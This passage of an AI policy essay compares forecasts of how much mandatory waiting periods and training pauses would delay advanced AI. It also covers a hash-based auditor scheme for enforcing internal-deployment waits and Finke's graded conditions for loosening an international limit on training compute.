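*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time each measure would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The figures for waiting periods assume that developers keep applying the waiting periods to new models.

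| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 5 months | – |

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model gains much less time. Lifland's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the forecasting model makes this figure slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, so the company loses little progress. Waiting periods gain more time because they apply to one model after another, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A 60-day wait would gain about four months, while Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. These estimates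 all have wide margins of error, and they come from a model of AI progress that had just failed to predict the 2026 speed-up.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests how to make such a wait enforceable. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model, and could use that model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The count might start at 10 days and rise to 90. Everyone would then know the earliest day on which the company could use the model.

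However, people who had not finished their Y2K work by the deadline risked system failures, while a waiting period ends whether or not the tests have found anything. To create similar pressure, a waiting period would need a rule that keeps models with serious unsolved problems out of use. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block such models, and the wait would give officials time to decide whether to do so.

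### When an agreement could loosen

International limits on AI raise the opposite question of when they should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO countries and China have limited the computing power used to train a model, and compares possible conditions for raising the limit. A good condition would be accurate, meaning that it holds only when the danger has really fallen. Members should also be able to verify it and to keep their freedom to leave, and it helps if earlier treaties have used it. These are some of Finke's grades:

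| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom of members | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |

Only a fixed period works like the Y2K date, and it scores worst on accuracy because the passage of time alone doesn't make anything safer. The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems too high. Finke warns that a period without incidents under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

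Finke recommends combining a date with a test of safety. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for loosening it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, a period based on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a large AI data centre. Finke takes the idea of postponing the hard decisions from the Vienna Convention, but he would impose limits from the first day because AI moves much faster than ozone loss did.

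The weakness is that the agreement would end if members still disagreed after five years, unless they agreed to extend the limits for two more. A country that wanted it to lapse might only have to refuse. Under the Montreal Protocol, the last cut in CFCs would go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it. An AI agreement could copy this by keeping its limits until a large majority accepted that the conditions had been met, which would put pressure on developers to show that their systems were safe. Finke prefers an end date on the grounds that governments may change their minds about AI quickly, and would be more likely to break an agreement they could not leave.
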